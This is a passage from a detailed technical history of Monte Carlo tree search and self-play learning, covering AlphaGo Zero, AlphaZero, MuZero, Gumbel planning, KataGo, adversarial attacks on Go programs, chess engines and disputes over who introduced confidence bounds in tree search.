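A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. DeepMind rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move:

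| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Even after training on millions of searches, AlphaGo Zero's network still played best with search. Without it, the network's Elo rating was 2,130 points lower, though still close to that of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

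The 100–0 score does not show how much the training loop contributed, because the network's design had also changed. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. Switching from the older design to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

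AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network and training as AlphaGo Zero, though it started from human games and kept AlphaGo's handcrafted inputs and playouts. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, so human data was unnecessary. The match doesn't show whether that data was harmful, because the programs also differed in other ways.

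Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games alone. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the three-day self-play network, but it was less accurate at predicting who would win. Within 24 hours of training, the self-play program was stronger than the one trained on human games. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some that professionals did not know. It was slow to learn ladders, which people learn early and which had also been a weakness of Crazy Stone.

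### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues made a few changes, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The value output predicts the expected result, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. The program no longer rotates and reflects positions, because the rules of chess and shogi are not symmetrical. The latest network always generates the self-play games, without first having to pass a 400-game test.

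DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The method is general, but a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* points out.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per search, and 5,000 TPUs generated the games: 44 million in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. In chess matches, with one minute per move, it searched 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move.

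The table gives AlphaZero's results from the December 2017 preprint and from the journal version a year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*:

| Game | Opponent | 2017, 100 games | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% won |
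| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% won |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that used alpha-beta search with handcrafted knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero.

Earlier chess programs based on MCTS had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero did better because MCTS averages over many evaluations, so the neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta passes a single evaluation up to the root, and it may be one of those errors. Bouzy and Helmstetter had described the same weakness of minimax with noisy playouts. But the preprint includes no test of alpha-beta with AlphaZero's network, so the chess result does not show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the evaluation.

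### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Fu and colleagues mention a dispute over whether AlphaZero's computing power gave it an unfair advantage in chess. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and there is no simple way to compare the two. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be extremely slow without them or similar chips.

Other conditions of the 2017 match could have hurt Stockfish. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. Its hash table, which stores positions it has already searched to avoid searching them again, was limited to 1 GB. Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions per move, many times more than such a table can hold. The match also used the 2016 version of Stockfish.

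The 2018 match addressed most of these points. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won. AlphaZero scored 57% over 1,000 games, counting draws as half, compared with 64% in the first match, so its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. The change in conditions may explain the drop, but AlphaZero had also been retrained.

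AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a newer version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. For the match against the opening library, DeepMind made AlphaZero's first moves slightly random to avoid repeating games, which made it lose more often.

The best evidence on hardware comes from matches in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, roughly equivalent to a tenth of the hardware. An advantage in computing power during play would therefore have to be more than tenfold to explain the result. These matches do not measure the cost of training, which was far beyond the means of most chess programmers.

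### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber, working in London, developed the same loop independently and called it Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They tested it on a 9 by 9 Hex board. The "expert" is a tree search, which is slow but plays well. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate the search and then guides the next search.

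They began by training a network to imitate ordinary MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. One version learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the share of visits each move received. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. When two moves receive nearly equal visits, confusing them does little harm, and training on visit shares teaches the network this.

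With more data, the network matched the MCTS it had learned from without doing any search itself, winning 87 of 162 games. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original MCTS. Doubling the number of simulations without a network would have raised the win rate only to 56%.

Anthony and colleagues then ran the full loop and compared it with the method from AlphaGo's second training stage, starting both from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster, reached a higher level and varied little over five runs. A separate run, starting with only the rules of Hex, produced a program that they tested against MoHex, the winner of many Olympiads. It won 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 simulations per move and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. They played against MoHex 1.0, the latest version available to them. MoHex 2.0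 was about 250 Elo points stronger on the 11 by 11 board, so they did not claim to have the best Hex program.

The algorithms differ mainly in detail:

| | Expert Iteration | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| First published | May 2017 | October 2017 |
| Target for moves | Visit shares | Visit shares |
| Target for value | Results of games finished by the network alone | Results of games played with search |
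| Training positions | One from each game | Every position |
| Evaluation in the search | Playouts, later combined with a value network | Value network |
| Guard against neglected moves | UCB1-style bonus | Root noise |
| When a new network takes over | Always | After passing a test |

Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did, which explains some of the differences. They did not have enough computation to play the number of games with search needed to train a value network, so they had the network finish the games without search. They also saved time by keeping playouts and RAVE in the search.

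By the Expert Iteration team's account, their first version, without value networks, was published after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper came out. The team also developed their value networks before it came out, but published them afterwards. Neither group could therefore have taken the basic loop from the other's publication.

The later version of Anthony and colleagues' paper cites AlphaGo Zero, describes it as an independent development of Expert Iteration and compares the two in an appendix. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not cite Expert Iteration, probably because of the timing. The AlphaZero preprint does cite it, as an "AlphaZero-like" method that had succeeded in Hex, although Expert Iteration had appeared seven months before AlphaZero.

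### Earlier versions of the loop

Lagoudakis and Parr introduced classification-based policy iteration, which uses simulation to train a policy, in 2003. The program runs many playouts after each possible action in a state and labels the action with the best average result as correct. A classifier learns to predict the correct actions, and its predictions guide the next round of playouts. Silver and colleagues recognise this method as a precursor of AlphaGo Zero's policy training. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it compares the immediate actions without growing a search tree, and it trains the policy to predict a single action instead of each action's share of the search visits.

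A later version also learned a value function from truncated playouts, so it had counterparts to both halves of AlphaGo Zero's loss, but it used linear formulas with handcrafted inputs instead of a deep network. It achieved the best results of its time in Tetris.

In 2014 Guo and colleagues used UCT to choose moves in Atari video games, which was too slow for real-time play, and trained a deep network to imitate its choices. The network played much faster but, as Anthony and colleagues point out, fell well short of UCT even after learning from 800,000 moves. Guo and colleagues never used the network to improve the search, so the search it imitated stayed the same throughout. Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero added this step, using the trained network to guide the tree search.

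### Is it still Monte Carlo?

AlphaZero's search does almost no random sampling, which is what "Monte Carlo" normally refers to. Without root noise, and with simulations run one at a time, the search returns the same visit counts whenever it is given the same position and network. AlphaGo Zero still had one random element, rotating or reflecting each position at random before the network evaluated it, but AlphaZero dropped this too.

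The case against calling AlphaZero's search MCTS is that the method was named for its random playouts, which did all the evaluation in Crazy Stone and MoGo. Fu and colleagues define MCTS by its use of randomised sampling and describe a simulation as running to the end of the game. Taken literally, their definition would exclude AlphaZero in a game without chance, although they class it as MCTS. A critic could call AlphaZero's search a best-first search with a learned evaluation function.

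However, selection, expansion and backup still work much as they did in 2006. Under Fu's broader account of the simulation step, a simulation can stop wherever the estimate is already good enough, and with a value network it stops immediately. UCT itself used an evaluation function in the 2006 sailing experiment. AlphaZero still uses random sampling, but in the training games rather than the search, and the network learns to estimate values from the results of those games.

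The second argument is stronger, because a definition that requires random playouts would also exclude some of the first experiments with UCT. If MCTS means growing a tree one simulation at a time and using the results so far to decide where to search next, AlphaZero's search qualifies, though "Monte Carlo" then describes the method's history better than how it works now.

### Visit counts as an approximate optimum

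AlphaZero's training target raises a theoretical question. Its selection rule was designed by hand, and the convergence proof for UCT does not cover it, so it is not obvious why visit shares should be a good policy to imitate. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found that the shares approximate the solution of a well-defined problem: find the move probabilities y that maximise

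Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / y(a) )

The first sum is the expected value of playing according to y, where Q(a) is the search's current estimate for move a. The second sum, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities P. Researchers call such a penalty a regulariser. Its weight is

λ = c √N / (K + N)

for K moves and N simulations, with c the exploration constant. The penalty shrinks as N grows, so the solution relies on the network at first and on the search's values later. The solution is

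y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues counted one extra visit for every move and proved that AlphaZero's rule always selects a move whose share of visits is no higher than its share in this solution. If the solution stays fixed, a move's two shares differ by at most (K − 1)/(K + N).

The three moves from the earlier illustration of AlphaGo's rule show how this works. They had received 10, 4 and 1 visits, and c was 1.5:

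| Move | Value Q | Prior P | Visit share, 15 simulations | Exact solution, 15 | Exact solution, 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 20% |
| Second | 0.2 | 30% | 28% | 38% | 78% |
| Third | 0 | 10% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

Only the second move has fewer visits than it would under the solution, and AlphaGo's rule selects that move. The last column assumes that the values do not change. With 1,500 simulations, the penalty is so small that the second move gets most of the probability despite its low prior.

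UCT has the same property with a different penalty and equal priors. The result therefore connects MCTS with learning methods, developed without tree search, that limit how far each update can move a policy. But it covers only a single position and takes the values there as given, without showing that they are correct, so it offers no protection in a trap tree.

The approximation is poor when the program runs few simulations. An excellent continuation found near the end of the search may get few visits, whereas the exact solution responds to the new value immediately. With 10 simulations, visit shares can only be multiples of 10%, and an untried move gets a share of zero. Grill and colleagues therefore used the exact solution to choose moves, guide the search and set the training target. Their version did better than AlphaZero's method on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and its performance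 depended much less on the number of simulations.

In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) took this further by removing the selection rule. Their program divides the simulations at each position among the moves in proportion to the network's probabilities, then calculates the exact solution at every position from the bottom of the tree upwards. Because the positions to be visited are known in advance, the network can evaluate a whole level of the tree at once. A search of 1,024 simulations in Othello took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390.

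The disadvantage is that the program cannot run extra simulations of a move that turns out better than expected. In Othello, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, the gain in speed outweighed this, and networks reached the same quality in about a third of the training time. Frankston and Howard call their method Monte Carlo tree search, but it does not use earlier results to decide where to simulate next. In that respect it is closer to the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues than to Crazy Stone.

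## MuZero and the use of tree search since 2019

AlphaZero learned without human games, but its search still needed a simulator programmed with the rules, which listed the legal moves, produced the position after each one and recognised the end of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind published as a preprint in November 2019 and in *Nature* in December 2020, replaces this simulator with a neural network that learns to predict the results of its moves.

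### Searching with a learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the network into three functions:

- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 frames of a video game, into an internal state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state.
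- The prediction function f takes an internal state and gives a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

MuZero applies h once, to create the root of the tree. Each simulation then has four steps:

1. Walk down from the root, choosing actions by a rule almost identical to AlphaGo's, until the chosen action leads out of the stored tree.
2. Call g once to get the reward and the new internal state, and store both.
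3. Call f once to get the new state's action probabilities and value.
4. Carry the value back up the path, adding the predicted rewards along the way.

Suppose a simulation in a video game takes two actions. MuZero predicts 2 points for the first and none for the second, and values the resulting state at 10 points. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so the second action is worth 0.997 × 10 = 9.97 and the first is worth 2 + 0.997 × 9.97 = 11.94. Video game scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales the averages in its tree to between 0 and 1 before it adds the exploration bonus.

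For training, the program picks a position from an earlier game, applies h, and feeds g the next five actions it took in that game. It adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted reward at each step closer to the real one and the action probabilities closer to the search's visit shares. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in video games it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The internal state doesn't have to record where the stones are, only what helps these predictions.

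MuZero plays without knowing the rules only in a limited sense. Its training games take place in a real environment, which enforces the rules and determines the winner, and the program receives a list of legal moves at the root of its search. Below the root it has neither the environment nor a list of legal moves, but the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its games. The search may also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

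### What MuZero achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, although it used a smaller network for each position in the tree. It also played 57 Atari video games, where methods that learn without planning had done best until then. In the table, 100% is the score of a human tester:

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
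| R2D2, the previous best | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from limited data by searching old positions again with the latest network and training on the new results. According to DeepMind (2020), it used the learned model for this replanning 90% of the time.

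During play, search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, possibly because the learned model was less accurate there. The network played Atari well even without search.

Search still helped training in at least one Atari game, Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network the same size as MuZero's on the game using Q-learning, a standard method that does not plan. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

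MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state, which does not suit games with dice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several later versions, including Stochastic MuZero for problems with chance and Sampled MuZero for problems with too many actions to consider each one.

### Planning with few simulations

Grill and colleagues had shown that visit shares are a crude training target when a search is short. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, showed that a short search can even make the policy worse. Their example has three moves and two simulations:

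| Move | Network's probability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 |

A program that picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities scores 0.2 on average, while one that searches the two most probable moves and plays the better one scores 0. Without root noise, AlphaZero's rule also spends its two simulations on those two moves. The third move, the only good one, then gets no visits, so training teaches the network to avoid it. Root noise sometimes brings the third move into the search, but it does not guarantee an improvement and can make a good policy worse.

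Danihelka and colleagues choose the moves to search by sampling without replacement. The program draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, and ranks the moves by

g(a) + ln P(a)

where P(a) is the network's probability. The top move in this ranking is an ordinary random draw from the network's policy, and the top n moves are n different draws. The program searches those n moves and plays the one with the highest

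g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value the search found and σ is any increasing function.

Both formulas use the same random numbers, which guarantees the improvement. Without the last term, the program would play the top-ranked move, which is equivalent to drawing a move from the network's policy. The last term can change that choice only in favour of a move with a higher value. The program therefore does at least as well on average as the network alone, provided that the search's values are correct. In the example, the third move is among the two sampled moves 49% of the time. At the settings Danihelka and colleagues used, the program almost always plays that move when it is sampled, so the average score rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

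Real searches return noisy estimates, so a program with more simulations needs a rule for dividing them among the sampled moves. Gumbel MuZero uses sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, it runs four rounds of 50 simulations and drops the worse half of the moves after each round. Each remaining move gets about three simulations in the first round, about six in the second, about twelve in the third, and 25 in the last. Unlike UCB1, sequential halving gives the last two moves the same number of simulations.

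Coulom had suggested in 2006 that a program should use a rule of this kind at the root, where only the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues make the same argument, citing work from 2011 and 2012, and, like Coulom, they treat positions deeper in the tree differently.

They also replaced visit shares as the training target. The new target raises the probability of searched moves that turned out better than the policy's average and lowers it for those that turned out worse. An unsearched move counts as average, so the network does not learn to avoid a move merely because the search did not reach it.

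The difference was greatest in very short searches. In 9 by 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and the Gumbel version again learned with two. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals in full-size Go and chess, so the change matters mainly where simulations take a lot of computation or the possible actions far outnumber them.

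Such problems are common outside games. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses Gumbel search in an exact optimisation method that repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) adapts the search to continuous actions.

### KataGo and the best human player

The strongest open-source Go program, KataGo, follows AlphaZero's design. David Wu published it in 2019 with changes that greatly reduced the computation needed for training. For example, its network also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, which gives it more to learn from than the result alone. Volunteers have contributed computing time since 2020, and by autumn 2026 they had generated more than 106 million training games, according to the KataGo project's training page.

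Since 2022, KataGo has searched a graph rather than a strict tree, so that different move orders that reach the same position can share one set of statistics. In August 2026 the project began moving its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In MoGo's day, the programs had needed the head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values two stones at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly, then won by 4½ and 11½ points.

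The time limits favoured Shin, who had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that under these conditions KataGo's lead over the best human is roughly two stones.

### Adversarial attacks on KataGo

A much weaker player can beat KataGo in an even game by exploiting a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe an adversary, a program trained only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

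The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The table shows how this adversary did against the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

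| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The drop from 97.3% to 72% is far too large to be chance, so search helps, but 50 games are too few to show whether the results in the last two rows really differ.

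For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Extra search probably helps so little because averaging cannot cancel an error that the network makes in nearly every position where the ring is still on the board. The estimate stays wrong until the search reaches the capture itself.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. The expert also won after giving the program nine handicap stones.

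KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contain such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

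| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

Although all four adversaries in the table still attacked rings of stones, the repeated retraining made attacks harder. Another adversary, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but 4% when it used 4,096.

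The transformer result makes it unlikely that KataGo's switch in 2026 will remove the weakness alone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may learn to judge whether groups are safe in a way that works in its own games but fails for rings, and it has no opponent that would expose the mistake.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

The strongest chess programs again use alpha-beta search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that aimed to reproduce AlphaZero's results, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. The leading alpha-beta programs, including Stockfish, then replaced their handcrafted evaluation functions with small neural networks. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This lets it evaluate millions of positions per second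 on ordinary processors.

Stockfish has won every season of the championship since. In the 2025 final it beat Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 50 Elo points. Leela scored between 41½ and 48 out of 100 in six consecutive finals against Stockfish, according to Blass (2026) in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. Leela missed the 2026 final, in which Stockfish won its 19th title by beating Reckless, another alpha-beta program, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

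AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish did not show how much of its advantage came from its search and how much from its evaluation. Alpha-beta programs overtook Leela, the best MCTS program, once they also had neural evaluations, which suggests that the evaluation mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because Leela runs a much larger network on graphics processors.

Stockfish, an alpha-beta program, also depends on Leela, which learned from self-play with tree search. The Stockfish developers trained version 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for version 19 they used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions.

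### Why poker needs other methods

Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. The value of a position in chess depends only on what can happen from there, while in poker it also depends on what a player would have done with other cards.

Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot and Alice is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand. She can bet 2 more chips, and Bob, who cannot see her hand, must then call or fold. Bob should always fold if Alice bets only with winning hands, and always call if she bets with every hand. Alice's best strategy is to bet with every winning hand and half of her losing ones, and Bob's is to call half the time.

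When Bob faces a bet, the value of calling depends on how often Alice bluffs, and he cannot work that out by searching forward from the bet. The best strategies also involve some randomness, whereas MCTS in its usual form looks for a single best move. An opponent could learn to exploit a program that always chose the same action in the same situation.

Poker programs have instead relied on counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays through the game many times. At each decision it adds up how much better each alternative would have done, and chooses alternatives with larger totals more often in later rounds. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues mention that this method beat professional poker players, but it is hard to scale to games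 with very many states. They point to a different learning method, based on regularisation, that has scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden information.

### Language models and proof search

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in January 2025. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from many thousands of options, compared with a few dozen moves in a chess position. DeepSeek limited how far each node could branch, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also had difficulty training a value network to judge unfinished reasoning. It reported that MCTS could improve answers when a good value network was already available, but that it could not get the model to keep improving through its own searches, as AlphaZero had.

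Formal proof is closer to a board game, because a proof assistant checks each step and whether the proof is complete. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines an AlphaZero-style search with a language model that suggests proof steps in Lean, and it learns from the proofs it finds. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike a move in a board game, a proof step can split a goal into several smaller ones. The program has to prove all of them, but it needs only one working step for each.

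## Who introduced what, and why citations disagree

Monte Carlo tree search has no single inventor. Its parts come from several decades of work on games, planning and operations research, and the people who first had an idea were often not the ones who popularized it. Gelly and colleagues trace Monte Carlo methods in games back to 1973, when Bernard Widrow and others applied them to blackjack. They credit Abramson with first considering random simulation in games without chance, but Go programmers later made it a standard method.

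The table gives the earliest known source of each idea and the people or programs that made it standard:

| Idea | Earliest known source | Who made it standard |
|---|---|---|
| Playout evaluation | Widrow and others, 1973, for blackjack; Abramson, 1987, for games without chance | Go programmers, starting with Bouzy and Helmstetter, 2003 |
| All-moves-as-first | Brügmann, 1993 | Gelly and Silver, 2007, as RAVE |
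| Confidence bounds in a sampled tree | AMS, by Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus, presented in 2002 and published in 2005 | Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006 |
| A tree built from repeated simulations | Péret and Garcia, 2004, for planning; Coulom, 2006, for Go | Crazy Stone and MoGo, 2006 |
| UCB1 at every node, with rollouts | Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006 | MoGo, 2006 |
| Crazy Stone's tree with UCT's selection rule | MoGo, 2006 | MoGo and the Go programs that followed it |
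| The name "Monte Carlo tree search" | Coulom, 2006 | Chaslot and colleagues, 2008, with their four steps |
| Move suggestions from a neural network | Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | AlphaGo, 2016 |
| Search results as a training target | Guo and colleagues, 2014, with a fixed search; Anthony and colleagues, 2017, in a loop | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |

Coulom usually gets the credit for building a tree from repeated simulations, and he deserves it for Go. But Kocsis and Szepesvári describe Péret and Garcia's 2004 planner, which Coulom also cited, as "rollout-based", their term for a search that builds its tree from simulations starting at the current state. Péret and Garcia worked on problems with a single decision-maker, whereas Coulom's Crazy Stone had to deal with an opponent and played each simulation to the end of a game.

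Coulom and the UCT team presented their papers less than four months apart, and neither paper cites the other. Both papers cite Bouzy and Helmstetter, Kearns and colleagues, Péret and Garcia, and the adaptive multistage sampling (AMS) algorithm, so the similarities between Crazy Stone and UCT probably come from shared reading. MoGo's sources are clearer, because Wang and Gelly stated which part they took from Crazy Stone and which from UCT.

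Crazy Stone and MoGo already used learned knowledge to favour likely moves, but that knowledge did not come from a deep network. Anthony et al. and DeepMind independently developed the training loop in the last row.

### The claim for adaptive multistage sampling

The main dispute concerns confidence bounds. In *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* (2016), an article in the INFORMS operations research magazine OR/MS Today, Chang, Fu, Hu and Marcus wrote that AMS was the first work to use upper confidence bounds in building sampled trees, and that it "is clearly the main seed for UCT".

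The dates support their claim to priority. They presented AMS at Cornell in April 2002, the same year Auer and colleagues published UCB1 and more than four years before the UCT paper. Péret and Garcia also tried a selection rule based on confidence intervals, but they published it later, in 2004.

Calling AMS the "main seed" is a claim about influence, which dates cannot prove. Chang and colleagues point out that both 2006 papers cite AMS and that Coulom called it a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm. The UCT paper's citation shows that Kocsis and Szepesvári knew of AMS by the time they finished writing, but not when they learned of it or whether it shaped their algorithm.

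Chang and colleagues also quote the UCT paper's description of AMS, but with cuts. The table goes through the whole passage:

| Point in the UCT paper | Quoted in the 2016 article? |
|---|---|
| AMS also samples selectively in MDPs with a fixed number of decisions | Yes |
| It is meant for problems where states rarely recur, so it samples the tree depth-first | No |
| It takes enough samples at each state to estimate the value well, and returns the estimate | Yes |
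| It does not store the estimate, so it has no information if it meets the state again | No |
| Like UCT, it passes averages up the tree and uses upper confidence bounds | Yes |
| Its theoretical results are similar, but independent samples make the analysis much easier | No |
| Its developers also tried passing up the maximum, and combinations that did better | No |
| UCT "degrades to this algorithm" when states are unlikely to recur | No |
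| UCT should do much better when many states near the root recur | No |

The cuts remove the description of how the algorithms differ, which makes AMS look closer to UCT than Kocsis and Szepesvári considered it. But they also remove the remark that UCT can degrade to AMS, which would have helped the case for AMS, so they may have been made just to save space. Fu printed the passage in full two years later.

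Fu concluded from it that the main difference is that UCT can exploit board positions reachable by several sequences of moves. This understates the difference, because even in a game where no two sequences lead to the same position, every UCT simulation starts at the root and reuses the results stored near it.

Neither quotation includes the preceding paragraph, in which Kocsis and Szepesvári name Péret and Garcia's planner, not AMS, as the work they believed was closest to their own. Péret and Garcia had compared uniform sampling with two selective rules, one based on confidence intervals and the other on Boltzmann exploration. On the sailing problem, searching further ahead sometimes led to worse decisions with uniform sampling, but not with either selective rule.

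In the UCT paper, Kocsis and Szepesvári took the sailing problem from Péret and Garcia, along with the method of constructing its evaluation function and the idea of deepening the search in phases. They introduced UCT as an improvement on the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues. The paper's only comparable borrowing from AMS appears to be the use of UCB1, which they could also have taken directly from Auer and colleagues.

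This does not rule out AMS as the inspiration, since researchers sometimes mention an important source only briefly. Kocsis and Szepesvári call introducing a bandit algorithm for choosing actions their main contribution, and acknowledge only near the end of the UCT paper that AMS had already used confidence bounds to control its sampling. Early drafts or correspondence could show whether they started from AMS or found it after designing UCT.

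Kocsis, Szepesvári and Coulom do not appear to have replied in print to the 2016 article. The closest thing to a reply is a remark that Chang and colleagues report from a 2012 workshop at Rutgers University. When a participant noticed how similar the algorithms were, one of the two UCT researchers told a member of the AMS group, "We cited your paper," which the UCT paper's reference list already shows. Chang and colleagues admit that most participants probably do not remember the exchange.

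Kocsis and Szepesvári also co-wrote the March 2012 survey by Gelly and colleagues. The survey credits Lai and Robbins with the principle of optimism under uncertainty, Auer and colleagues with a simple way to apply it, and Kocsis and Szepesvári with applying it to MCTS. The AMS paper is not among its 25 references. The omission is weak evidence about influence, since the survey was a short magazine article, but helps explain why many readers never heard of AMS.

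### What Coulom meant by the name

Coulom called AMS a "Monte-Carlo tree search algorithm" and described his own approach as similar to it. Chang and colleagues present these remarks as one quotation, although they come from different sections of *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The quotation also omits Coulom's objections to bandit theory and his judgment that AMS's way of averaging results is "simple but very inefficient". At the time, Crazy Stone did not use UCB1, the rule that made AMS distinctive, so UCB1 did not contribute to the program's success in Turin.

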